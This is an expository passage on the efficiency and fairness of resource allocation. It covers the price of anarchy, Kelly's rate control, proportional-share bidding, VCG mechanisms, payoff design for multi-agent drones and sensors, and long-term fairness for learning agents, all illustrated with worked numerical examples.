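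With ten users, the toll reduces each user's payoff from 0.0083 to 0.0025, while the owner collects 0.225. If the owner pays each user a fixed 0.0225, each ends up with 0.025, three times its payoff without the toll. The refund has to be fixed in advance, though. If the owner instead splits whatever it collects equally, each user gets back a tenth of its own toll, and the toll has to rise from 0.45 to 0.5 to have the same effect.

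### The price of anarchy

The fraction in the table is the game's price of anarchy, the total at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible total. A value of 1 means that selfish choices do not reduce the total. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance the Internet loses because no authority runs it, and Papadimitriou introduced the name in 2001. When the totals are quantities to be minimised, such as travel times, the ratio is at least 1. Some papers also invert the ratio for utilities, so a guarantee of 3/4 appears as 4/3.

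The definition uses the worst equilibrium because a game can have several. In the slides' version of the commons game, the link fails if the load reaches 1, and nobody receives anything. The slides give $1/(n+1)$ as the unique solution, but the failure rule creates others. If every user sends 1, the link fails whatever any single user does, so nobody can gain by changing alone. Total utility is then zero, and so is the price of anarchy. Without the failure rule, payoffs would be negative when the load exceeds 1, so users would cut back.

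*Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) also describes the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. For ten users it is 33 percent with or without the failure rule. This measure suits cases where a designer can propose an equilibrium and the agents only have to stick to it.

On roads, the loss depends on how sharply delay rises with traffic. In the earlier two-road example, the road where traffic adds delay is faster than the fixed 60-minute road unless every driver takes it. They all take it, so the average trip is a third longer than under the best plan. Roughgarden and Tardos report that the increase is never more than a third in a road network of any size, if each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic.

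That limit no longer holds when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Suppose the second road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers on it. Everyone still takes it and spends 60 minutes, but a planner who kept 21 percent of drivers off it would reduce the average travel time to 17 minutes.

The price of anarchy also depends on the welfare function. In one of Roughgarden and Tardos's examples, $m$ programs each choose one of $m$ identical machines, and a program's cost is the number of programs on its machine. Choosing at random is an equilibrium because every machine has the same expected load. The average cost is then less than twice what it would be with one program on each machine. But if the planner measures cost by the load on the busiest machine, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost grows without limit as $m$ increases.

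### Splitting the problem between users and the network

The utility lost in the commons game was easy to calculate because everyone had the same known payoff, but a network operator doesn't know its users' utility functions. *Rate control for communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) developed a way to maximise total utility without that knowledge, building on a 1997 paper by Frank Kelly. The full problem is to maximise $\sum_r U_r(x_r)$ without exceeding any link's capacity. Kelly's approach splits it into two easier problems.

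- **User's problem:** given a price $\lambda_r$ per unit, user $r$ chooses how much to spend, $w_r$, to maximise $U_r(w_r/\lambda_r) - w_r$.
- **Network's problem:** given only the amounts $w_r$, the network chooses the feasible rates that maximise $\sum_r w_r \log x_r$.

Shadow prices connect the two problems. The shadow price of a link is the amount by which one more unit of its capacity would raise the maximum, so a link with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero. A user's price $\lambda_r$ is the sum of the shadow prices along its route. An agent with utility $w \log x$ spends exactly $w$ at any price, so the logarithm in the network's problem makes each user's bill equal the amount it offered, whether or not the user's own utility is logarithmic.

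When total utility is at its maximum, the slope of each active user's utility function equals the sum of the shadow prices on its route. If a user's slope were higher, giving it slightly more would add more utility than the other users lost. A user that takes the price as given also spends until its slope equals $\lambda_r$. So when the users and the network have both solved their own problems at the same prices, the rates satisfy the conditions for maximum total utility, and because the utilities are concave, no other rates do better.

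In the example with two links and three flows, if each user's utility is $2\sqrt{x}$, the rates that maximise total utility are 0.2 for the long flow and 0.8 for each short one. Each link has a price of 1.118 per unit of rate. The long flow's user pays for both links and spends 0.447, while each short flow's user spends 0.894. A network given only these three amounts reaches the same rates by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates, weighted by the amounts, even though no user has a logarithmic utility.

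The prices still have to be found. If the users and the network took turns solving their problems completely, starting with everyone offering 1, the link price in this example would jump back and forth between 1.5 and 0.83 forever. The 1998 algorithm avoids this by making small, continuous changes. As Kelly (2003) writes it in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, each user's rate follows

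$$\frac{dx_r}{dt} = \kappa_r\Bigl(w_r - x_r \sum_{j \in r} \mu_j\Bigr), \qquad \mu_j = p_j(\text{total flow on link } j).$$

Link $j$ marks a fraction $\mu_j$ of its packets, and the fraction rises with the load. The user increases its rate steadily in proportion to $w_r$ and reduces it in proportion to the marks it receives. The constant $\kappa_r$ sets how fast the rate adjusts.

Suppose two users offer 0.1 and 0.2, each starts sending at a rate of 0.3, and the link marks a share of packets equal to its load. The load is 0.6, so each user receives marks at a rate of 0.18. The first user slows down because 0.18 is more than the 0.1 it offered, and the second speeds up because 0.18 is less than its 0.2. They settle at sending rates of about 0.18 and 0.37, where they receive marks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Neither user has to know how many others are on the link.

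Kelly and colleagues prove that the rates settle by showing that $\sum_r w_r \log x_r$ minus a congestion cost for each link only rises as the algorithm runs. The derivative of this quantity with respect to user $r$'s rate $x_r$ is $w_r/x_r$ minus the prices on the user's route, which is positive exactly when the algorithm raises that rate. If users also keep adjusting $w_r$ to solve their own optimisation problem, the rates settle where total utility minus congestion costs is greatest. The congestion costs appear because links start marking packets before reaching capacity. In a second version of the algorithm, links adjust their prices according to supply and demand, and users set their rates from those prices.

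### Users who anticipate their effect on the price

Treating the price as fixed is reasonable for one flow among thousands, but a large user can see that its own bid moves the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, calculated how much total utility is lost when users take this effect into account. In the simplest case, users bid for a single link of capacity 1. Each pays its bid $w_r$ and receives the fraction $w_r/\sum_s w_s$ of the link, so the price per unit is the sum of the bids. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), several distributed computing systems have used this rule to share resources.

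A user who bids more also raises the price of the capacity it was already getting. If its share of the link is $s$, its best bid satisfies

$$U_r'(s)\,(1 - s) = \text{price}.$$

A price taker would leave out the factor $1-s$. A user with 1 percent of the link therefore behaves almost like a price taker, while a user with half the link bids as if extra capacity were worth only half its true value.

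Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the users still achieve at least 3/4 of the greatest possible total utility. The theorem requires at least two users, each with a utility function that is measured in money, smooth, increasing, concave and not negative at zero capacity. The total counts the users' utilities before payment, since the payments are transfers to the link's owner.

The proof first replaces each utility function with a straight line that has the same slope at the equilibrium. The equilibrium depends only on those slopes, so it stays the same, and the replacement can only make the ratio worse. Now scale the highest slope to 1, so that the best total is 1, and let $d$ be the share of the user with that slope. The price is $1-d$. The total is lowest when very many small users split the rest of the link. Each of them acts as a price taker, so each must value capacity at about $1-d$.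 The total is then

$$d + (1-d)^2,$$

which has a minimum of 3/4 at $d = 1/2$.

In the worst case, one user values the link at 1 per unit and many others value it at 1/2. Total utility is highest when the first user gets the whole link, but at equilibrium that user gets only about half. Roughgarden and Tardos calculate that the first user's share is $n/(2n-1)$ when there are $n$ users. With ten users, that share is 53 percent, and total utility is 76 percent of the maximum. With only two users, total utility can't fall below 83 percent of the maximum for any pair of valuations.

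The loss here is much smaller than in the commons game because the link is always exactly full. Selfish bidding can lose utility only by giving capacity to users who gain less from it, so no utility is lost if all users are identical. The worst-case allocation is also more equal than the optimum, so a planner who cared about the small users might prefer it.

The guarantee needs the condition on utility at zero capacity because, like the price of fairness, it depends on where zero utility is set. Subtracting 0.5 from the first user's utility in the worst case changes nobody's behaviour, but the users then reach only half of the best possible total utility.

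The 3/4 guarantee extends to networks in which users bid separately for each link, but an equilibrium may not exist without an extra rule. If a link has spare capacity, some user can save money by bidding less for it, until all bids reach zero and nobody gets any capacity there. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting a user request capacity for free on a link where nobody else is paying.

Other changes weaken the guarantee. In a follow-up with the same main title, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis study links that can supply more capacity at a higher cost, and find that the loss can reach about 34 percent. Users with limited budgets may be unable to bid what capacity is worth to them. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) counts each user's value only up to that user's budget, and finds that the guarantee falls to half the best total.

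Roughgarden and Tardos reported that no equally simple mechanism could guarantee more than 3/4, under a particular definition of simplicity. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, have since found one that still asks each user for a single number $\theta_i$ and charges everyone the same price per unit. The earlier limit must therefore depend on narrower conditions than those two. The new mechanism treats each user as if its utility were $\theta_i$ times the alpha-fair function, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It guarantees a fraction

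$$\frac{1+2\sqrt{\alpha}}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2}$$

of the best total. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the same as Kelly's mechanism and guarantees 3/4. At $\alpha = 1/4$ it guarantees 8/9, because a user with half the link now bids as if extra capacity were worth 80 percent of its true value instead of 50 percent.

The guarantee approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, but a designer can't set $\alpha$ to 0 because the mechanism would then become an auction in which the highest bidders share the link equally. With $n$ users, total utility in that auction can be as low as $2/n$ of the maximum.

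### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

If users report their whole utility functions instead of a single number, a planner can reach the best total exactly. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, chooses the allocation with the greatest total reported utility, then charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. Agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = (\text{the others' best total without } i) - (\text{the others' total in the chosen allocation}).$$

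Suppose three agents want two identical hours of server time.

| Agent | Value of first hour | Value of second hour | Hours received | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without A, B and C would get the hours, which would be worth 11 to them. With A present, B and C get 7 between them, so A pays 4. Without B, A would take both hours and get 16 instead of 10, so B pays 6.

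Lying can't help an agent, whatever the others report. A's payoff is its own value plus the value the others get, minus what the others could have had without A. A's report doesn't affect the last part. The first two parts add up to total utility, so A does best when the mechanism maximises the true total, which it does when A reports truthfully. If A claimed that a second hour was worth 8, it would get both hours and pay 11, and its payoff would fall from 6 to 5.

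In the worst case for Kelly's mechanism, VCG would give the whole link to the user who values it at 1 and charge that user 1/2. But VCG is often impractical for a divisible resource. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that a user would need to report infinitely many values to describe its utility for every possible share. Users may also pay different prices for the same amount, as A and B do here.

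### Other welfare functions and unbalanced payments

VCG works because its payments give each agent a reason to want the greatest total utility. They don't help a planner with a different objective. In the earlier example, two agents share one unit of a resource, and A gains 4 per unit while B gains 1. If both tell the truth, a planner who maximises the lower utility gives each agent a utility of 0.8. Without payments, both have a reason to understate their rate, because the planner gives more of the resource to an agent that seems to gain less from each unit.

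VCG payments create a different reason to lie. If B reports truthfully, it must pay 3.2, because its presence reduces A's utility from 4 to 0.8, and B's payoff is −2.4. If B instead claims to gain 100 per unit, the planner gives it only 4 percent of the resource, and its payoff rises to about −0.12. B lies to push the planner towards giving A everything, the allocation with the greatest total utility.

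Truthful methods for other goals usually require some sacrifice. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel found one for maximising the product of utilities that needs no payments but discards part of the resource. It guarantees each agent about 37 percent of the utility that agent would get from the allocation with the greatest product.

The payments may also not sum to zero. If the planner maximises the sum of utilities, A gets the whole resource and pays 1, the amount B would have gained from it. The planner can't simply give this money to B, because B would then receive whatever value it had claimed, up to 4, and so would claim almost 4.

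A refund keeps agents truthful only if an agent's report doesn't affect its own refund, and no refund of this kind can return all the money in every case. Suppose each agent's rate can be any positive number and the winner pays the loser's rate. The payment is 1 when both rates are 1, and 4 when both are 4, so the payments in these two cases add up to 5. When one rate is 1 and the other is 4, the payment is 1 whichever agent has the higher rate, so the payments in those two cases add up to 2. But A's refund depends only on B's rate, and B's only on A's, so both pairs of cases involve the same four refunds. To return all the money, those refunds would have to add up to both 5 and 2, which is impossible.

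If B owns the resource at the start, the mechanism runs short of money instead. A pays 1, which is what B gives up, and B receives 4, which is what the sale adds to A's utility, so somebody else has to supply the missing 3. A fixed price of 2 would balance the payments and give neither agent a reason to lie, but if A valued the resource at only 1.5, it would prevent a sale that would raise total utility.

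## Can payoffs be designed so that self-interested agents reach a good total?

The VCG mechanism requires agents to report their values, and its payments often don't sum to zero. Neither is a problem when the agents are machines and a designer writes their payoffs, because the designer already knows what each task is worth and no money changes hands. A team of robots may be too large or too spread out for one computer to collect all their information and send back orders in time, so each robot can instead maximise a payoff that depends only on what it observes nearby.

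Suppose two drones each choose one of two sites to film. Site A is worth 1 and site B is worth 0.4. The total is the combined value of the sites filmed, counting each site once, so the best total is 1.4, with one drone at each site. The designer could split each site's value equally among the drones there, or give each drone a payoff equal to its marginal contribution, which is the total with that drone present minus the total without it, keeping the other drone's choice fixed.

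| Choices | Total | Payoffs under equal shares | Payoffs under marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at A, one at B | 1.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Both at B | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

Under equal shares, a drone at B gets 0.4 and would get 0.5 by joining the other at A, so both end up at A and the total is 1. Under marginal contribution, a second drone at A gets nothing because it adds nothing to the total, so the drones separate and the total is 1.4. But the payoffs are now 1 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each, and their Jain's index falls from 1 to 0.84. If two companies own the drones and keep what they earn, the owner of the drone at B may object, especially if the other drone got site A only by choosing first.

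### Paying for marginal contribution

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer named this payoff the "wonderful life" utility in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. (In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, a man sees what his town would have been like without him.) It belongs to a larger family, which *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls difference utilities and others call difference rewards:

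$$U_i(a) = W(a) - D(a_{-i}).$$

Here $a$ lists all the agents' choices, $W$ is the total, and $D$ can be any function of the other agents' choices, $a_{-i}$. Since agent $i$ can't affect $D$, it can raise its payoff only by raising the total.

If $D$ is zero, every agent receives the whole total. This creates the same incentives as marginal contribution but needs much more communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that each router in a large network would have to know the traffic delivered by the entire network at every step. A drone that receives its marginal contribution needs to know only the value of its site and whether another drone is there. Giving every agent the whole total also makes learning harder, because each agent's payoff varies with everything the others do.

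VCG makes a similar comparison but lets the other agents choose again. Without the drone at A, the drone at B would move to A, and the total would fall only from 1.4 to 1. VCG would therefore give each drone a payoff of 0.4.

### Potential games

A *potential game* has a single function of all agents' choices, called the potential. Whenever one agent alone changes its choice, its payoff and the potential change by the same amount.

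Setting each agent's payoff to its marginal contribution produces a potential game whose potential is the total. When agent $i$ changes its choice, the total without $i$ stays the same, so $i$'s payoff and the total change by the same amount. At the best allocation, no agent can raise the total by changing alone, so no agent can raise its own payoff, and the allocation is an equilibrium. If the agents take turns switching to choices that raise their own payoffs, the total rises with every switch. There are finitely many allocations, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

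Equal shares also produce a potential game here, but with a different potential. A site worth $v$ with $k$ drones contributes $v(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ to it. The potential is 1.5 if both drones are at A, 1.4 if they separate, and 0.6 if both are at B. The drones reliably reach the maximum of this function, with both at A, but that arrangement does not give the greatest total.

Marginal contribution payoffs don't guarantee the best total either, because agents can stop switching before they reach it. Suppose one drone can reach two sites worth 1 each, while another can reach only the first site or stay idle. If the first drone picks the shared site, the second would add nothing there and may stay idle. The first drone gets 1 at either site, so it has no reason to move, and the total is 1 instead of 2. This is a *coverage problem*, in which each site's value counts only once, however many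 agents cover it. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) show in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that an equilibrium under marginal contribution always achieves at least half of the best total in such problems. Giving every agent the whole total as its payoff has the same worst case.

### Shapley value shares

Equal shares can leave no equilibrium when agents differ in ability. Suppose both sites are now worth 1. A drone with a good camera captures the full value of a site alone, and a drone with a poor camera captures 0.4. Together at one site, they capture 1. Under equal shares, the poor drone prefers to join the good one, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but the good drone prefers to be alone, because 1 is more than 0.5. The good drone therefore moves to the other site, the poor drone follows, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

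The Shapley value gives each agent the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the agents at a site could arrive. If the good drone arrives first, it adds 1 and the poor drone adds nothing. If the poor drone arrives first, it adds 0.4 and the good drone adds 0.6. The good drone's share is therefore 0.8 and the poor drone's is 0.2. The poor drone now does better alone, so the drones separate and stay apart.

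*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) compares these rules. If a site's value depends only on how many agents are there, Shapley shares are equal shares, which is why the drones with identical cameras had an equilibrium. In general, Shapley shares take much longer to compute than the alternatives. For one agent at a site with 20 agents, the Shapley formula covers 524,288 possible groups of earlier arrivals, while marginal contribution needs only the site's value with and without the agent.

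| Rule | Does an equilibrium always exist? | Is the best allocation always an equilibrium? | Worst equilibrium in coverage problems | Do payoffs add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Only if agents are interchangeable | No | 1/2 of the best | Yes |
| Marginal contribution | Yes | Yes | 1/2 of the best | Not always |
| Shapley value | Yes | No | 1/2 of the best | Yes |

The figure of 1/2 for equal shares is a limit that large groups approach. Suppose ten drones can all film a site worth 1, and each can also film a private site worth 0.1. If all ten go to the shared site, each gets 0.1 and none gains by leaving. The total is 1, but it could be 1.9.

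### Payoffs that have to add up

In some applications, the payoffs must add up to the total, for example because the agents' owners divide real revenue. Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, proved that no payoff rule with this property can guarantee that the best allocation is an equilibrium.

The original two sites show why. When both drones are at A, they share a payoff of 1, so at least one gets 0.5 or more. Suppose that drone can also reach B, but the other can reach only A. The total is highest, at 1.4, when the first drone goes to B. But it would get only 0.4 there, so it chooses A and the total is 1. Favouring the other drone would solve this case, but the same problem would return if the first drone were the one limited to A. To avoid the problem in both cases, the rule would have to depend on which sites each drone can reach,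 not only on which drones are at a site.

Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, found a second limit. If payoffs are local and add up to the total, guaranteeing an equilibrium requires computing a Shapley value, which can be impractical in large systems. They avoid both limits by letting payoffs also depend on a *state*, which is extra information that changes over time. For instance, the state could record which drone reached a site first. If the first arrival received the site's whole value, the payoffs would still add up to the total, and in the example the better-paid drone would go to B once the other was at A.

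Gopalakrishnan and colleagues dropped the requirement that payoffs add up and asked which rules always have an equilibrium. They proved that every such rule pays agents Shapley shares of some value function, though not necessarily the true one, and may give agents different weights or priorities. Marginal contribution fits this description. It pays out 1 when one drone films a site worth 1, and nothing when two do. If those payouts were the site's true values with one and two drones, the first drone to arrive would add 1 and the second would subtract 1. Each drone's average over the two orders of arrival would then be 0, which is what marginal contribution pays.

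All these rules produce potential games, or close variants in which each agent's payoff changes in proportion to its weight. This surprised researchers, because potential games are a small part of the games that have equilibria. The theorem is strict because the rule must work whatever sites exist and whatever combinations of them each agent can choose. A designer who knows more, for example that each agent can choose only one site, may be able to use other rules.

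### Computing the best rule

If agents are interchangeable, a payoff rule can be a list of numbers $f(1), f(2), \dots$. Each of the $j$ agents at a site worth $v$ receives $v f(j)$. Equal sharing uses the list $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, and marginal contribution in a coverage problem uses $1, 0, 0, \dots$. Any such list produces a potential game, so an equilibrium exists whichever numbers the designer chooses.

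Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, showed how to find the list with the best price of anarchy. The designer must fix the list before knowing how many sites there will be or which agents can reach them. The worst case is therefore taken over infinitely many games, but two observations make the problem manageable.

Only two of an agent's options affect the ratio, its choice at the worst equilibrium and its choice in the best allocation. Deleting the rest changes neither total. Each site can then be described by its value and the number of agents that choose it only at the equilibrium ($a$), only in the best allocation ($b$), or in both ($x$). Finding the worst game therefore means choosing how much total value to assign to each triple $(a, x, b)$, which is a linear program that standard software solves quickly. A similar program with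 $n+1$ unknowns finds the best list for up to $n$ agents.

For coverage problems, the answer has a simple formula. If $f(1) = 1$, the list never increases, and at most $k$ agents can choose the same site, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{1}{1+\chi}, \qquad \chi = \max_{1 \le j \le k-1}\bigl\{\, j f(j) - f(j+1),\; (k-1) f(k) \,\bigr\}.$$

The designer wants $\chi$ to be as small as possible. Setting the first expression equal to $\chi$ for every $j$ gives $f(j+1) = j f(j) - \chi$. If $\chi$ is too small, the list soon starts to grow. At $\chi = 0.5$, for example, it is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3.5. With no limit on the number of agents, the smallest $\chi$ that keeps the list from growing is $1/(e-1)$, or about 0.582, where $e \approx 2.718$. The list is then 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and so on, and every equilibrium achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent,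 of the best total.

Martin Gairing had already found this rule in 2009. Its guarantee equals the best that any fast central algorithm can achieve when all agents have the same options, unless P = NP. It is also higher than the 50 percent guaranteed by giving every agent the designer's own objective.

The rule does better because it avoids the worst cases of both simpler rules. In the example where one drone stayed idle, the rule would give that drone a payoff of 0.418 for joining the first at the shared site. The first drone's payoff would then drop from 1 to 0.418, so it would move to the other site, and the total would reach 2. In the example with ten drones, each drone gets about 0.065 at the shared site, less than the 0.1 it would get at a private site, so some leave.

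Two agents at a site together receive only 0.836 of its value, so the payoffs don't add up to the total. Paccagnan and colleagues show that this rule would not have been found with the usual technique for proving such guarantees. That technique gives tight results only when payoffs add up to the total, so equal shares always come out as best.

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, tested the approach on 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles choose among 11 targets. Each vehicle can reach at most two targets and hits its target with probability 0.8, so sending a second vehicle to the same target still raises the chance of a hit.

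| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Worst share seen |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal shares | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Best rule | 68.8% | 80.2% |

They also simulated 100 wireless stations that each store up to five popular files for nearby users. They could not compute the best total for problems this large, but the best rule satisfied more requests than equal shares did, both in the worst case and on average. The stations reached an equilibrium within 11 rounds of updates in the runs that the researchers examined in detail.

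No payoff rule can guarantee a good total when agents produce far more together than apart. Suppose ten agents each choose between a private site, where an agent produces 1, and a shared site, where $j$ agents together produce $j^2$. The best total is 100, with everyone at the shared site. But if everyone starts at a private site, an agent who moves alone still produces only 1, so under equal shares nobody gains by moving and the total stays at 10. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal shares are optimal for problems of this type, so no rule can guarantee more than 10 percent of the best total here.

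### Improving the worst equilibrium can spoil the best one

At the original two sites, the rule with the best guarantee does no better than equal shares. It gives each drone 0.418 when both are at A, slightly more than the 0.4 available at B, so both stay at A and the total is 1. Marginal contribution has a weaker guarantee but reaches a total of 1.4 here.

Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for rules that use only local information. In coverage problems, the best equilibrium may achieve as little as

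$$\min_j \frac{1}{1 + (j-1)f(j)}$$

of the best total. Any payment for sharing a site can therefore keep agents together when they should separate. But without such a payment, an agent may stay idle when its arrival would have pushed another agent to a better site.

Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, found a second conflict, between performance at equilibrium and performance after one round, in which each agent chooses once in turn. The same lists are the best compromises for both conflicts. The figures below follow from the two papers' formulas, with no limit on the number of agents.

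| Worst equilibrium, at least | Payoff when two share | Payoff when three share | Best equilibrium, at least | After one round, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0 | 85% | 46% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0 | 75% | 43% |
| 62% | 0.39 | 0.16 | 72% | 39% |
| 63.2% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 63.2% | 0% |

The first row is marginal contribution, and the last is the rule with the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium. The last step isn't worthwhile, because it raises the worst-case guarantee only from 62 to 63.2 percent and removes the one-round guarantee completely. The rule in the third row also separates the two drones, because a drone gets 0.33 for sharing A, less than the 0.4 at B.

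Giving agents more information can remove the trade-off between improving the best equilibrium and improving the worst. Ramaswamy and colleagues tell each agent the most valuable unfilmed site that it, or any agent whose place it could take directly or through a chain of moves, can reach. If the agent can itself reach a site just as valuable that no other agent is covering, it receives its marginal contribution. Otherwise its payoff comes from the list that starts 1, 0.418. The worst equilibrium then achieves at least 63 percent of the best total, and the best allocation is always an equilibrium. For instance, when both drones are at A, each can reach B, the only unfilmed site, so each receives its marginal contribution of 0 and has a reason to move to B.

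### Short-run and long-run performance

A good equilibrium is of little use to agents that don't have time to reach it, and in some games reaching one can take exponentially many steps. The long-run rule can also fail early on, as in this invented example. Ten drones choose in turn. All of them can film a shared site worth 1, and each also has a private site. The private sites are worth slightly less than the payoffs on the best list for ten agents: just under 1 for the first drone, just under 0.418 for the second, and so on down to 0.065 for the tenth.

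Under the long-run rule, each drone in turn gets a slightly higher payoff at the shared site than at its private one, so all ten go there. The total is 1, while the best possible is about 3.35. In the second round, the first five drones leave because the site has become crowded. Under marginal contribution, only the first drone goes to the shared site and no drone moves after that, although the tenth drone should have taken its place.

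| Rule | Share of the best total after one round | After two rounds and from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rule | 30% | 89% |
| Marginal contribution | 72% | 72% |

Adding more drones of this kind would push the first figure towards zero. Konda and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee more than half of the best total for every problem with diminishing returns after any fixed number of rounds. Marginal contribution already guarantees half after one round in coverage problems. Extra rounds may therefore help in a particular case, as they did for the ten drones, but they don't improve the best available guarantee.

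These are worst cases, and typical differences may be small. Konda and colleagues simulated 100 random problems in which 20 sensors watched 30 locations, and each sensor had a 50 percent chance of detecting an event at a location it watched. After one round, the rule designed for the short run did best in the worst of the 100 problems. On average, the rules performed almost equally well, and results barely changed after the second round.

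## What happens when learning agents share a resource?

A designer can judge a team of sensors or drones by its members' final positions. When agents share a resource for months, the designer must also decide whether the allocation should be fair at every moment or only over the whole period.

Suppose a computer serves two agents. It can serve one at a time, giving that agent 1 unit per step, or both at once, which wastes some capacity and gives each 0.4 units. A planner adds up the square roots of what the agents get, and can apply the square root at three different points.

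| Plan | Square root of each step's amount | Square root of each agent's long-run average | Square root of each agent's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Serve both at once | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Flip a coin once and always serve the winner | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Taking turns is unequal at every step but equal on average, so it scores higher than serving both at once in the last two columns and lower in the first. The single coin flip looks fair only if it is judged before the coin lands. If the planner just added up the amounts, each plan would have the same score in all three columns.

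The right column depends on the resource. Two people who run overnight computing jobs lose little by taking turns, but two patients who need oxygen can't wait for their turn.

### Expected utility and the utility of the expectation

Researchers face the same choice when agents learn to balance several kinds of reward, such as speed and safety. They can apply the utility function to the expected reward, $u(\mathbb{E}[p])$, or take the expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(p)]$. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, recommend $u(\mathbb{E}[p])$ when agents play a game many times and the user cares about the average result. $\mathbb{E}[u(p)]$ is correct when the user cares about the result of a single play. The two are equal when utility is linear.

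With other utility functions, the choice can determine whether an equilibrium exists. In a hypothetical example, two housemates each buy one packet of tea or coffee a week and share everything. A's utility is the sum of the squares of the two amounts, so A prefers a lot of one drink. B's utility is the product of the two amounts, so B wants some of each. If utility depends on each week's purchases, there is an equilibrium in which each housemate buys tea or coffee with equal probability.

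If utility depends on the average amounts, there is no Nash equilibrium. B can always make the two averages equal by buying coffee as often as A buys tea, but A can always make them unequal by buying the same drink every time, so one of them always has a reason to change. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that games with nonlinear utilities may lack a Nash equilibrium under $u(\mathbb{E}[p])$, even though Nash's theorem guarantees one when players maximise expected utility.

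### Fairness over a whole period

In *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022) distinguish slot-fairness from horizon-fairness. Slot-fairness applies an alpha-fair function at every time step, while horizon-fairness applies it to the utilities that agents accumulate over a period. They argue that horizon-fairness reduces total utility less than slot-fairness does.

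Suppose the radio mast's two users keep swapping places, so that each is near the mast half the time. Applying max-min fairness at every step gives each user 20 megabits per second, for a total of 40. If fairness is instead judged over the whole period, the mast can always serve whoever is near. Each user then averages 50 megabits per second and the total is 100, so the price of fairness falls from 60 percent to zero.

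This plan is easy to find if the mast knows how the users move. Si Salem and colleagues study a controller that has to choose each allocation $x_t$ before it learns the agents' utilities $u_t$ for that step. They measure its performance by *fairness regret*,

$$\max_x F_\alpha\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t u_t(x)\Bigr) - F_\alpha\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t u_t(x_t)\Bigr),$$

in the worst case over possible utilities, where $F_\alpha$ is the sum of alpha-fair utilities and $T$ is the number of steps. The first term is the score of the best single allocation, chosen with hindsight.

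They prove that no controller can make this regret vanish if the utilities can change without restriction. For example, suppose a controller has to divide one unit a day between two agents for 50 days, to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their daily averages over 100 days. For the next 50 days, one agent gets 1 unit a day regardless of what the controller does, and the other gets nothing. With hindsight, the controller should have given everything to the agent that later gets nothing, so that both averaged 1/2, but there was no way to tell in advance which agent that would be. If it splits the resource equally, the averages are 3/4 and 1/4, and making both periods longer doesn't reduce the shortfall.

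The regret can vanish if changes are limited, for example if demand is periodic or only occasionally disrupted. Si Salem and colleagues give a policy for such cases that simultaneously learns a weight for each agent and an allocation that does well on the weighted sum of utilities. They tried it in numerical examples where computer caches share the work of serving files.

Vanishing regret guarantees only that a learner eventually does about as well, on average, as the best fixed allocation, and an allocation that changes over time can do much better. At the mast, the best fixed split of time gives each moving user an average of about 31, compared with 50 when the mast adjusts the split as they move.

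### Why a fair objective is harder to learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions work. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counted slightly less, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. If a team's objective is the sum of its members' returns, the designer can regroup it:

$$\sum_i \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t} = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i r_{i,t},$$

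where $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The team can then learn as if it received one combined reward at each step.

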